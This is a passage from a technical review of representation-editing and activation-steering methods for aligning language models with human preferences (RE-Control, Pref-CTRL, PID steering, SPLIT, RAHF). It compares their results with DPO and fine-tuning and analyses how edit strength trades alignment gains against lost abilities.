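Kong and colleagues tested RE-Control on prompts from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared each model's answer with the reply that a human labeller had preferred in the dataset, and the win rate is the share of 300 prompts on which it scored the model's answer higher. The final version of the paper, for the NeurIPS 2024 conference, gives these figures for Vicuna-7B:

| Method | Win rate | Average reward | Hours to generate |
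|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 57.6% | 5.894 | 0.60 |
| Fixed edit at the last layer | 64.3% | 5.907 | 0.65 |
| Prompt asking for helpful, detailed, polite answers | 66.0% | 5.913 | 0.69 |
| Controlled decoding with the reward model | 72.3% | 5.458 | 47.43 |
| Controlled decoding with the value function | 74.6% | 6.105 | 32.13 |
| RE-Control | 75.6% | 6.214 | 0.85 |
| RE-Control and the prompt | 80.3% | 6.267 | 0.93 |

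With 300 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 to 3 points. The gains over the unedited model and the fixed edit are too large to be chance, but the lead over controlled decoding with the value function could be chance. RE-Control also beat the unedited model by 15 to 18 points in three other tests, one with Falcon-7B on HH-RLHF and one each with Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B on Stanford SHP, a dataset of Reddit comments that users had voted up or down.

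Controlled decoding leaves the hidden states alone. It scores several candidate tokens and adds the scores to their probabilities. The slightly faster version in the table used RE-Control's own value function, so on this test most of the quality seems to come from the value function rather than from how the program applies it. In the other three tests, RE-Control beat that version by 7 to 17 points. Kong and colleagues suggest that editing hidden states is more flexible than changing token probabilities. As tested, however, RE-Control's edits directly change only the token probabilities. Only the token scores depend on $o_t + u_t$, so the edit affects later tokens only through the token that the program draws.

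RE-Control's clear advantage is speed. The 30 steps added about 40% to Vicuna's generation time. The table exaggerates the lead over controlled decoding, the slowest method, because the program can't batch prompts when it decodes with the reward model. In a comparison that allowed for this, both methods had about 155 minutes, and the win rate was 75% for RE-Control and 62% for controlled decoding.

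The lead over the fixed edit is harder to interpret, because the fixed edit had two disadvantages besides being fixed. Kong and colleagues trained a linear layer to predict the reward from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, then used its weights as the steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker found that directions that predict a property well are usually poor for steering. The vector was also added at the last layer, where its effect can vary least with context. A mean difference added in the middle layers would have been a stronger baseline.

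Answer length may also have helped RE-Control. GPT-4 was told to treat level of detail as a merit, and the paper doesn't report how long the answers were. In one example, a user wants a gun that nobody will notice, partly for criminal purposes. The unedited model declines in one sentence, and the edited model gives the same sentence and adds three more on the law, responsible handling and emergency services. In other examples, the content of the answer changes. When asked for the easiest way to lie one's way to the top of an organisation, the unedited model suggests exaggerating one's skills, while the edited model recommends honest work.

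These results support premise 4, that moving hidden states can yield answers people prefer, to the extent that GPT-4's preferences match people's. They don't depend on premise 3, because the value function doesn't need stable directions. But RE-Control's reward model was trained on human labels, so it lacks the main advantage of AlignEZ, which doesn't need them.

### The comparison with DPO and PPO

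Kong and colleagues also fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF with DPO and PPO, using LoRA. RE-Control's answers had an average reward of 6.214, compared with 6.089 for PPO and 6.048 for DPO. In the first version of the paper, from June 2024, they wrote that RE-Control also had a higher GPT-4 win rate than both. In the final version, they left that sentence out and called RE-Control "a competitive alternative to LoRa-based fine-tuning methods".

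The reward model used to compare the methods had also scored the answers on which RE-Control's value function was trained, and its scores helped determine the step size and the number of steps. RE-Control was therefore optimised for the score later used to rank it. PPO also maximises a reward model's score, but DPO doesn't use a reward model. We would therefore expect RE-Control to score higher than DPO even if people liked the two equally well.

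The difference is also small. A reward lead of 0.166 corresponds to winning about 54% of comparisons under the formula that converts rewards into choice probabilities. And the DPO model may have been undertrained, since Kong and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which is low for LoRA.

### Adding preference pairs: Pref-CTRL

A value function trained by RE-Control sees one answer per prompt with a score attached, and never a direct comparison. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, add the human preference pairs to its training. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the states at the end of the preferred and rejected answers, and $s_N$ the state at the end of the model's own answer. The first new loss is

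$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma\big(V(s^+) - V(s^-)\big),$$

the same loss that trains a reward model. The second is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \big(V(s_N) - V(s^+)\big)^2 .$$

If the values are 2 for the preferred answer, 1 for the rejected one and 1.5 for the model's own, the margin loss is 0.31 and the regularisation loss is 0.25. With the margin loss alone, training could always lower the loss by moving the values of the two human-labelled answers further apart. The regularisation loss prevents this by keeping the preferred answer's value close to that of the model's own answer, which must match its reward. But it also trains $V$ to treat the model's ordinary answers as equal to the preferred ones, even when they are worse.

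Ashrafi and colleagues tested Pref-CTRL on HH-RLHF and SHP with the models Vicuna-7B and Hermes 3 8B. Three language models judged the answers to 1,000 prompts from each dataset against the human-preferred answers. Each cell below gives the results for DPO (trained with LoRA), RE-Control and Pref-CTRL, in that order.

| Data and model | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | DeepSeek-R1 distilled as judge | GPT-5.1 as judge | Average reward |
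|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna | 71.8 / 66.8 / 73.5 | 70.7 / 66.7 / 70.0 | 56.3 / 53.5 / 53.7 | −2.34 / −2.65 / −2.45 |
| SHP, Hermes | 83.5 / 79.8 / 80.4 | 79.1 / 74.8 / 76.4 | 65.8 / 60.9 / 61.4 | −2.15 / −2.30 / −2.17 |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna | 85.1 / 81.9 / 82.9 | 89.0 / 85.4 / 85.6 | 81.2 / 73.3 / 74.6 | −5.59 / −5.41 / −5.29 |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes | 86.8 / 85.5 / 85.7 | 78.7 / 84.0 / 84.3 | 75.8 / 73.1 / 73.6 | −4.30 / −4.32 / −4.27 |

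Pref-CTRL beat RE-Control in all 12 comparisons, by 1.4 points on average, but half of the differences are 0.5 points or less. Ashrafi and colleagues mark 11 of the 12 as statistically significant, including three of 0.2 points, which is a net difference of two prompts in 1,000. A difference that small can't be significant in a test of wins and losses. Even if the two methods differed on only those two prompts, about one random resample in seven would include neither prompt and so show no difference. Perhaps the test used the judges' scores from 1 to 10 instead. Pref-CTRL is probably a real improvement, but a small one except on SHP with Vicuna.

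With value functions trained on SHP or HH-RLHF, Pref-CTRL also beat RE-Control by about two points on two new datasets: PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety questions, and Nectar, a set of prompts with ranked answers from many language models. On Nectar, both methods won only about a third of the time, probably because they were compared against answers from stronger models.

A model edited with a value function can still give clearly harmful advice. In one example, a mechanic whom the assistant has already helped to invent fees asks for more ways to rip off customers. With RE-Control, the model recommends selling a new transmission to someone who needs an oil change, while with Pref-CTRL it declines and suggests offering car washes.

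### What is left of the 2024 claim

DPO beat Pref-CTRL in 10 of the 12 comparisons, with an average lead of 1.8 points across all 12. It beat RE-Control in 11, including all four settings under GPT-5.1, the most recent judge, where it led by 2.7 to 7.9 points. These results don't support the sentence that Kong and colleagues dropped, that RE-Control wins more often than DPO.

Kong and colleagues made their comparison on HH-RLHF with Vicuna. In the same setting, the 2026 experiment reproduces their result on reward, with both editing methods scoring higher than DPO. But all three judges prefer DPO, and GPT-5.1 prefers it to RE-Control by almost eight points. The reward model, UltraRM, had again supplied the scores for training the value functions. The results are consistent with edits that raise UltraRM's scores in ways that other judges don't value.

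The two experiments differ in other ways. Ashrafi and colleagues trained DPO with a learning rate five times as high, allowed answers of 256 tokens instead of 128, and took 100 gradient steps instead of 30. The higher learning rate may explain much of DPO's better results.

The results partly support the weaker claim, that editing is a competitive alternative. On most comparisons the edits came within a few points of DPO without changing the language model's weights. However, the 2026 table leaves out the unedited models, so we can't tell how much the edits contributed to the high win rates. On HH-RLHF with Hermes, Ashrafi and colleagues also tried another method that takes little compute, conditional activation steering (CAST), which adds a fixed vector only when the hidden state meets a condition. It won 86.0%, 79.9% and 74.7% of the time under the three judges, and Pref-CTRL was ahead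 only under DeepSeek. A fixed vector with a good rule for when to use it may therefore do about as well as a hundred gradient steps per token.

Each of those steps runs the value function forwards and backwards, and the value function for Vicuna has about 34 million weights. Thirty steps need roughly 2 billion multiplications per token, and a hundred need about as many as the language model itself, which uses almost 7 billion.

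### Over-optimisation

More steps raise the predicted value, but beyond some point the answers get worse. Kong and colleagues varied the size and number of steps on 1,000 prompts. Larger steps first raised the average reward and then lowered it. With more steps, the reward rose, fell and rose again, while diversity and coherence dropped to nearly zero, meaning that the text repeated itself and had little to do with the prompt. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, also rose and then fell as the number of steps grew.

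One of the two problems is overshooting, which happens because the gradient is accurate only near the original state. In the burglar example, a single step of size 3 leads from (2, 0) to (−1, 3), where the value is −4, lower than at the start.

The other is over-optimisation, in which the prediction keeps rising while the quality falls. The value function has seen only states that the unedited model produced, and elsewhere it extrapolates. Suppose that an edit of size $x$ changes the true quality by $x - x^2/4$, while the value function, trained on small values of $x$, predicts a gain of $x$. Each step of size 0.5 then adds 0.5 to $x$:

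| Steps | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 12 | 6 | −3 |

Four steps are best, eight undo the gain and twelve do real damage, but the prediction gives no warning of it.

Developers must therefore use some other measure to decide when to stop. Kong and colleagues chose the settings that maximised the sum of reward, diversity and coherence on held-out prompts. This is a weak safeguard because diversity and coherence together come to only about 1.4 for Vicuna, so an edit that reduced both to zero but added 1.5 to the reward would still have raised the sum.

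A higher reward can come with a lower win rate, even before the text breaks down. On Falcon-7B, controlled decoding with the value function raised the average reward from 3.4 to 4.4, while RE-Control raised it only to 3.5. Yet RE-Control had the higher win rate, 58.0% against 49.6%. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna, Pref-CTRL trained with the margin loss but without the regularisation loss also had a higher reward than RE-Control and a lower win rate under all three judges.

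The regularisation loss is one remedy, since restoring it raised both measures in that test. Another is to steer towards a chosen score instead of maximising it, as Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) do in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, using a value function trained in a similar way. In the example above, a target of 2 would stop the edit after four steps. But this requires knowing the right target, and there is no obvious one for general preference. The trade-off between the strength of an edit and the damage it does also applies to fixed vectors.

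### Feedback between layers: PID steering

Control theory offers another kind of correction, which works from layer to layer and needs no value function. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) treats the layers of the network as successive moments in time. The error $r(k)$ is the mean difference at layer $k$ between the desired behaviour and the behaviour to be changed. Adding a multiple of the current error, as CAA does, is what engineers call proportional control.

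Proportional control has a known defect, which a simplified version of the paper's model makes visible. Suppose the error after each layer is what the correction left over plus a disturbance of 1 that the layer introduces:

$$r(k+1) = r(k) - u(k) + 1.$$

If the correction is half the error, the error settles at 2, where each layer removes 1 and adds 1 back. It never reaches zero. The standard cure is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), which engineers use in everything from factories to aircraft. It adds two terms to the correction. With $S(k)$ for the sum of the errors at all earlier layers and $\Delta(k)$ for the change in the error since the previous layer, the correction is

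$$u(k) = g_P\, r(k) + g_I\, S(k) + g_D\, \Delta(k),$$

where the three constants $g$ set the strength of each term. The sum keeps growing as long as an error remains. In the example, with $g_P = 0.5$, $g_I = 0.1$ and no derivative term, an error that starts at 2 falls to about zero within ten layers. The accumulated correction can then carry the state past its target, and the derivative term reduces this overshoot by responding to how fast the error changes. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the integral term cancels only the part of the disturbance that the edits can reach, so some error may remain.

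The main experiment tested whether PID steering makes models less toxic on 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out offensive text. According to a toxicity classifier, it reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% for Llama 3 8B. The fairest comparison is with the same method without the integral and derivative terms, which reached 0.68% and 1.21%. Full PID steering did better in both models, but by no more than the spread between runs.

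Nguyen and colleagues describe the reduction as about eightfold under both the classifier and a language model acting as judge. Under the judge, however, the rate fell only from 13.4% to 2.9% for Gemma (a factor of 4.6) and from 15.0% to 4.4% for Llama (a factor of 3.4). Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 1.8 points for Gemma and 0.8 for Llama.

Although PID steering uses a feedback controller, it computes the errors in advance from averages over two sets of prompts, rather than reacting to the answer as the model writes it. This yields one fixed vector for each layer, so every prompt gets the same edit at a given layer. PID steering therefore helps the edits reach an average target more accurately, whereas RE-Control tries to choose a target for each context. An average target suits toxicity because less toxicity is better on nearly every prompt, which isn't true of refusal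 or length.

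## Edit strength and the loss of other abilities

PID steering lowered MMLU scores by one or two points, and RE-Control produced much worse text when its edits were too large. Both results bear on premise 5, that editing does little harm to a model's other abilities. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews similar findings for contrastive activation addition. Strengths of +1 and −1 lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of points, while large strengths produced text that GPT-4 and human readers rated as worse. The premise therefore depends on how quickly the harm grows with edit strength, and whether it is still small when an edit is strong enough to be useful.

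### Measuring the size of an edit

A strength is a number that multiplies a vector, so the same strength can mean very different things in two models. Pham and colleagues scaled their steering vectors to length 1, then used a strength of 40 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 3,500 in Gemma-2-27B-it. The likely reason is that Gemma's hidden states are much longer. A fairer measure divides the length of the edit by the length of the hidden state that it changes:

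$$\rho = \frac{|\alpha|\,\|v\|}{\|h\|}.$$

If $v$ is perpendicular to $h$, an edit with $\rho = 0.1$ turns the hidden state by 6 degrees and barely lengthens it. An edit with $\rho = 1$ turns it by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer. An edit with $\rho = 10$ turns it by 84 degrees, which leaves little of the original direction. Each block rescales its input to a standard length, so the change in direction affects the block more than the change in length.

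AlignEZ doesn't require choosing a strength, because its $\tanh$ moves the hidden state by at most one unit along each direction. But that doesn't fix $\rho$. With 100 directions, the whole edit at one layer is at most $\sqrt{100} = 10$ units long, which would have little effect on a model that needs a strength of 3,500. This may be one reason AlignEZ so often tied with the unedited model.

### Linear gain

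Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derive one law for how much an edit improves alignment and another for how much it reduces helpfulness. They score each answer +1 if it shows the desired behaviour and −1 if it doesn't. Alignment $B$ is the average score, which equals the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one. Helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer to a general question. The name is a little misleading, because this measures knowledge and skill rather than how much people like an answer.

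The edit adds a vector of length $r$ at each of several layers. The first assumption is that this moves the final hidden state by a distance $\lambda r$. The second is that the direction of this movement separates good answers from bad ones: along it, the unembedding column of every aligned token lies at least $\Delta$ beyond that of every misaligned token. The edit then raises each aligned token's score by at least $\Delta\lambda r$ more than any misaligned token's, which multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least $e^{\Delta\lambda r}$. In terms of $B$, this gives

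$$B(r) \ge \tanh\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\lambda r + \operatorname{arctanh} B_0\right),$$

where $B_0$ is the alignment without an edit. (The theorem as printed lacks the factor ½, but the proof has it.)

Suppose $\Delta\lambda = 1$ and the unedited model gives an aligned answer 25% of the time, so that $B_0 = -0.5$. The guaranteed alignment at $r = 1$, 2 and 3 is −0.05, 0.42 and 0.74. The first two steps add almost the same amount, and the third adds less because $B$ can't exceed 1. If $B_0 = -0.99$ instead, the first step adds only 0.02. The gain is therefore roughly linear only for a model that already gives aligned answers some of the time.

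The second assumption is strong. Wolf and colleagues also prove a version that allows a few unlikely bad tokens to lie on the wrong side, but its guarantee holds only up to a certain edit strength. A stronger edit could make those tokens likely.

### Quadratic loss

For questions unrelated to the behaviour, Wolf and colleagues assume that the edit adds random noise to the scores of the most likely tokens. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 60% and two wrong answers have 20% each. Relative to the correct answer, the edit raises one wrong answer's score by $x$ and lowers the other's by $x$. The probability of the correct answer becomes

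$$P = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.2\,e^{x} + 0.2\,e^{-x}}.$$

For small $x$, $e^x + e^{-x}$ is about $2 + x^2$, so the linear effects cancel and leave a quadratic one. The probability falls to 57.1% at $x = 0.5$ and to 49.3% at $x = 1$, so doubling the edit makes the loss almost four times as large.

The theorem itself puts a ceiling on the probability of a correct answer:

$$P(r) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,c\,(1 + k r^2)}.$$

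Here $P_0$ is the probability without an edit, $k$ grows with the variance of the noise, and $c$, which is between 0 and 1, measures how loose the bound is. In the experiments, $c$ was at most about 0.5. With $P_0 = 0.6$ and $c = 0.5$, the ceiling starts at 75%, which is above $P_0$, so the theorem doesn't rule out that a small edit improves the answers.

Wolf and colleagues conclude that small edits do relatively little harm to performance. An upper bound on performance can't prove this, because a model that lost all its abilities at the slightest edit would also stay below it. The cancellation in the example makes the conclusion plausible, but it needs experimental evidence.

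### The best strength

If an edit of length $r$ gains $ar$ and costs $br^2$, the net benefit is $ar - br^2$. Its slope, $a - 2br$, is zero at

$$r^* = \frac{a}{2b}.$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.05$, the best strength is 3, where the gain is 0.9 and the loss is 0.45. At twice that strength, the loss equals the gain. Half the best strength still gives three-quarters of the maximum net benefit, with a quarter of the loss incurred at the best strength. A strength 20% above or below the best reduces the net benefit by only 4%.

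This works only if the gain in alignment and the loss of other abilities are measured in the same units, so someone has to decide how much lost ability a point of alignment is worth. A developer who gives the loss twice as much weight should halve the edit strength.

### The measured curves

Wolf and colleagues tested both laws by making the base model Llama 2 13B less harmful and less racist, and its chat version more harmful and more racist. They took the top principal component from 128 pairs and added it at between 9 and 20 layers. Contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones didn't work on the base model, because it complied with both, so they contrasted good and bad answers to harmful requests instead, much as preference pairs do. They measured alignment on 100 harmful instructions and 100 racist statements, and ability on MMLU questions about international law, medical genetics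 and computer science.

Alignment followed an S-shaped curve, and a coefficient of 2.5 was enough to change its sign for every behaviour. The probability of a correct answer peaked at a coefficient near zero and fell on both sides, roughly as a parabola. Scores on a programming test, which needs answers of many tokens, had the same shape. Wolf and colleagues call the loss at 2.5 "still not too great", but their fitted constants, taken at face value, imply a large loss, lowering a 60% chance of a correct answer to between 39% and 53%.

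The theory matches the shapes of the curves better than it matches the constants. Fitting the alignment curves required values of $\Delta\lambda$ from 0.5 to 3, while direct measurements on the hidden states gave 0.1 to 0.4. The theory can't yet predict the best edit strength for a given model, so developers must still measure the curves. Wolf and colleagues expect fine-tuning to protect other abilities better than editing does, because its many small steps don't have to add noise to unrelated answers.

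### Where the laws stop holding

Accuracy can't keep falling quadratically, because a model that guesses at random among four options is still right 25% of the time. The measured curves levelled off at that accuracy.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive a similar law in a different way. They study cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the actual next token of ordinary text. In a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, cross-entropy rises with the square of the steering strength, but only when the strength is near zero. The rise has no linear term because training has already minimized the loss, so the slope at zero strength is zero.

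They also prove that, under a very strong edit, a real transformer's final rescaling leaves only the direction of the steering vector, so the output no longer depends on the prompt and the cross-entropy stops rising. Experiments on eleven models showed both the U-shape near zero and the plateau. At a strength of 200, a vector for joy made words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" some of the most likely next tokens.

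The argument about the lowest point applies only to the quantity that training minimised. A model isn't at its best on every benchmark, so a small edit could improve some scores. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports such improvements from several weak edits. Editing in the opposite direction removed the improvement or turned it into a decline, as expected from a linear effect.

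Linear effects matter for general preference because it is related to ability, whereas the second law requires the two to be unrelated. People prefer correct answers, and they may also prefer confident or cautious ones. If the edit changes accuracy by $-cr$ as well as $-br^2$, the best strength becomes $(a-c)/(2b)$, and when $c$ is larger than $a$, no positive strength helps. A preference direction that favours accuracy would make $c$ negative, and editing would then reduce accuracy less than Wolf and colleagues' theory suggests.

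### Preference and utility as log-odds

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate the two effects by using the same pair of answers to measure both. For each prompt they take an answer $A_p$ that shows the target quality and a matching answer $A_n$ that shows its opposite, such as a favourable and an unfavourable review of one restaurant. They then compute

$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P(A_p)}{P(A_n)}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P(A_p)+P(A_n)}{1-P(A_p)-P(A_n)}.$$

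Preference measures how strongly the model favours one review over the other, and utility measures how likely it is to write either one. If an edit raises the probability of the first review from 2% to 6% and lowers that of the second from 8% to 2%, preference rises from −1.39 to 1.10 and utility falls from −2.20 to −2.44.

Utility is a crude measure of competence because it counts every good review except the expected one as a failure. An edit that only changed how the model phrased its review would lower utility.

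Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA updates and direct changes to one weight matrix in Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. All three methods produced similar curves. Preference rose linearly at first, then curved and levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions, then levelled off.

They explain the decline by where hidden states normally lie. During training, the later layers meet only the states that ordinary text produces, which occupy a small region of the space, called the activation manifold. A strong edit moves a state out of this region, and the later layers can't process it reliably. Xu and colleagues describe this with a factor $D(m)$, which is 1 inside the region and shrinks as the strength $m$ grows:

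$$\text{preference} = (\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b, \qquad \text{utility} = \beta_u D(m) + b_u.$$

If $D(m) = 1/(1 + m^2/100)$, $\alpha = 1$, utility starts at 4 and the other constants are zero, then preference rises from 1.9 at a strength of 2 to 5 at a strength of 10, and falls to 4 at a strength of 20. Utility at the same strengths is 3.8, 2 and 0.8. Increasing the strength beyond 10 therefore lowers preference as well as utility. Near zero, $D(m)$ is about $1 - m^2/100$, so the loss is again quadratic.

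Wolf and colleagues, however, assume a different cause, random noise in the answer scores. In that case, edits of the same length should reduce other abilities by about the same amount. But if the loss comes from moving hidden states out of their usual region, an edit that keeps them inside it could preserve most of those abilities.

Xu and colleagues report that their formulas explain more than 95% of the variation in most settings. But the preference formula has nine adjustable constants and the utility formula has eight, since $D(m)$ has separate constants for positive and negative strengths. Formulas with this many constants can fit almost any smooth curve. A harder test is to fit the curves on training prompts and predict the results on new ones. For mean-difference vectors in Gemma, the preference curve explained 99% of the variation on power-seeking questions, but on psychopathy questions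 its predictions were worse than using the average. The experiments are better evidence for the shape of the trade-off than for the explanation of it.

### Training an edit to preserve utility

Xu and colleagues use their analysis to design a training loss called SPLIT. If $\mathcal{L}_p$ and $\mathcal{L}_n$ are the negative log-probabilities of the two answers, the loss is

$$\lambda_p \mathcal{L}_p + \lambda_n \mathcal{L}_n + \gamma \max\big(0,\ \theta - (\mathcal{L}_n - \mathcal{L}_p)\big).$$

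The first two terms keep both answers likely, which protects utility. They include the worse answer because a well-formed bad answer is evidence that the model can still write. The last term raises preference only until it reaches the margin $\theta$.

On AxBench, a SPLIT vector in Gemma scored 1.85 out of 2 for expressing the target concept, compared with 1.16 for a mean difference and 0.48 without an edit. On a combined score that also counts relevance and fluency, SPLIT scored 1.65, the mean difference 1.06 and the unedited model 0.50. SPLIT's lead over RePS, an earlier method that also trains on preferences, was much smaller, at 0.09 on the combined score in Gemma and 0.01 in Qwen. With only 80 test prompts, those two leads could be due to chance. The gain over the mean difference is large, but SPLIT, like MetaSteer, needs training.

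### Ways to limit the loss

One remedy is to edit only where needed, as conditional activation steering does. A-PSR, a trained method, uses a gate to set the edit strength for each token based on its hidden state. Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested it with SteerScope, a suite that compares 23 methods and measures eleven side effects on knowledge, mathematics, language and safety. In Gemma-2-9B-it, A-PSR raised expression of a target concept by 1.30 points out of 2, and the side effects averaged 12% of each measure's range.

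Their breakdown of the results for the smaller Gemma-2-2B-it gives all figures as changes on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column covers prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
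| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The mean difference lost nearly as much relevance and fluency as it gained in concept. A-PSR had the largest gain but lost over four times as much relevance as prompting. Across all eleven side effects, no editing method in either model gained more than prompting without also doing more harm. This is the strongest evidence against premise 5, although it probably overstates the harm from editing for general preference. The target concepts were unrelated to the prompts, so expressing them was bound to pull answers off topic, whereas a more helpful answer should stay on topic.

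Another remedy keeps the length of the hidden state fixed and only rotates it towards the steering vector. Later layers add their updates to the edited state, so an edit that makes the state 41% longer reduces the relative size of those updates to 71% of what it was. Rotation prevents this, but a large rotation can still produce an unusual state. In SteerScope, a rotation method called Spherical Steering improved the combined score for concept, relevance and fluency only slightly in Gemma-2-2B-it, by less than 0.1.

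The third approach keeps hidden states within their typical range. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) introduces activation capping, which uses a direction that measures how closely a model is keeping to its usual assistant persona. If the component along that direction is below a threshold, capping raises it to the threshold, and otherwise changes nothing. With a threshold of 5, a component of 3 becomes 5 and a component of 7 stays at 7. The paper set the threshold near the 25th percentile of 912,000 sampled answers, which was roughly the average for the normal assistant. The same rule would suit a preference direction because it would not change answers that are already good.

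What counts as typical depends on the text, though. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that a threshold set on English would not trigger an edit to the model's default state in English, but would in all thirty other languages tested, even when nothing was wrong.

### Choosing the strength

Developers usually try several strengths and keep the best, which requires measuring both the gain and the loss. Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose narrowing the search first. The developer finds the largest strength at which the output still depends on the prompt and hasn't collapsed onto a few tokens. The developer then picks the strength below that limit that produces the most of the desired quality without raising cross-entropy by more than a set amount.

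Developers can set the limit and the cap without labels. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of ordinary web text, which any developer could do. The gain is harder to measure. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each answer showed the target concept, and SteerScope's strengths are also based on a model's scores. That works for joy, which is easy to recognise. For general preference, a judge that scores longer answers higher would favour whichever strength makes answers longest within the cap.

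Researchers also need to choose the strength using prompts that aren't in the final test. Pham and colleagues tried eleven strengths on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and reported the best result. They used about half of 81 questions to find the vector and the rest to evaluate it, so they apparently chose the strength on the same 40 or so questions they reported results for. Their gains of about four points amount to fewer than two questions, and the best of eleven tries could exceed the average by that much through luck.

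Human judgements would solve the problem of the biased judge at a modest price. If one strength beats another by a net 5 points and people call 40% of the comparisons ties, detecting the difference takes about 1,000 comparisons, or roughly $1,000 at Lambert's lower price. Strengths near the best one work almost as well, so testing three or four widely spaced strengths should be enough. But the table suggests repeating the check in every language the model will serve, since a mean-difference edit reduced relevance more than twice as much in other languages as in English.

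## Edits that are trained, and fine-tuning seen as an edit

Editing supposedly differs from fine-tuning because it leaves the weights alone, but the difference is smaller than it sounds. Many layers multiply their input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ and add a constant vector $b$, called the bias. A developer who always adds the same steering vector at such a layer could store it in the bias and ship the result as a new model. Xu and colleagues use this to write steering, LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning as one formula:

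$$h = (W + m\,\Delta W)\,x + (b + m\,\Delta b).$$

A steering vector changes only the bias, LoRA changes only the matrix, and full fine-tuning changes both. All three have a strength $m$ that the developer can raise or lower afterwards.

It is more useful to order the methods by what the developer trains. For one layer with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the options are:

| What the developer trains | Change to the hidden state | Trained numbers |
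|---|---|---|
| Nothing | computed from recorded hidden states | 0 |
| A vector | the same in every context | 4,096 |
| A map on hidden states, rank 4 | depends on the hidden state | 32,772 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | depends on the layer's input | 32,768 |
| The whole matrix and bias | depends on the layer's input | 16.8 million |

The main difference in this table is between the second and third rows, because from the third row on the edit varies with the text. Whether the trained numbers count as "weights" matters mainly for running the model. A developer can merge a LoRA adapter into the weights so that it adds no overhead, but merging is impractical for a server that offers many adapters at once.

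### RAHF: an edit that becomes an adapter

RAHF (representation alignment from human feedback) belongs to both camps. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering*, define a change to the hidden states and then train weights to reproduce it. They start from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, already fine-tuned on HH-RLHF, and use preference pairs from UltraFeedback. The method has three steps:

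1. Teach the model to tell good answers from bad ones. In the variant with one model, RAHF-SCIT, the preferred answers go with an instruction to be "a good, respectful and honest assistant" and the rejected ones with an instruction to be a bad one. RAHF-Dual instead fine-tunes one copy of the model on the preferred answers and another on the rejected answers.
2. Run the same query and answer through the network twice, once under each instruction, and subtract the hidden states token by token. This gives a difference $v_l$ at layer $l$. RAHF-Dual runs them through its two models.
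3. Train a LoRA adapter on the original model so that its hidden states move by $\alpha$ times that difference.

For an answer $r$ to a query $q$, let $p$ be the instruction that matches the answer and $p^*$ the opposite one. The contrast in the first step comes from maximising

$$\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(r \mid p, q) - \log \pi(r \mid p^*, q)\big),$$

which makes each answer more likely under its own instruction than under the other. The loss in the third step is

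$$\big\| h_l^{\text{LoRA}} - (h_l^{\text{base}} + \alpha v_l) \big\|.$$

Suppose a token's hidden state is (1, 2) in the original model, (1.4, 2.1) under the good instruction and (1.2, 2.3) under the bad one. The difference is (0.2, −0.2). Liu and colleagues used $\alpha = 5$, so the adapter should produce (2, 1). Once it does, the developer no longer needs the instructions or the differences.

Because both runs use the same text, $v_l$ can't reflect a difference in length or topic between two answers, as a mean difference over ordinary preference pairs can. It can still reflect a preference for length that the model learned in the first step. $v_l$ also varies from token to token, so RAHF doesn't rely on premise 3, that preferences lie along a few stable directions.

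GPT-4 judged the results on two tests. AlpacaEval compares answers to 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10 in 80 two-turn conversations.

| Method | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the preferred answers | 73.5% | 4.77 |
| PPO | 44.7% | 4.78 |
| DPO | 83.7% | 5.68 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 87.4% | 5.51 |
| RAHF-Dual | 87.0% | 5.74 |

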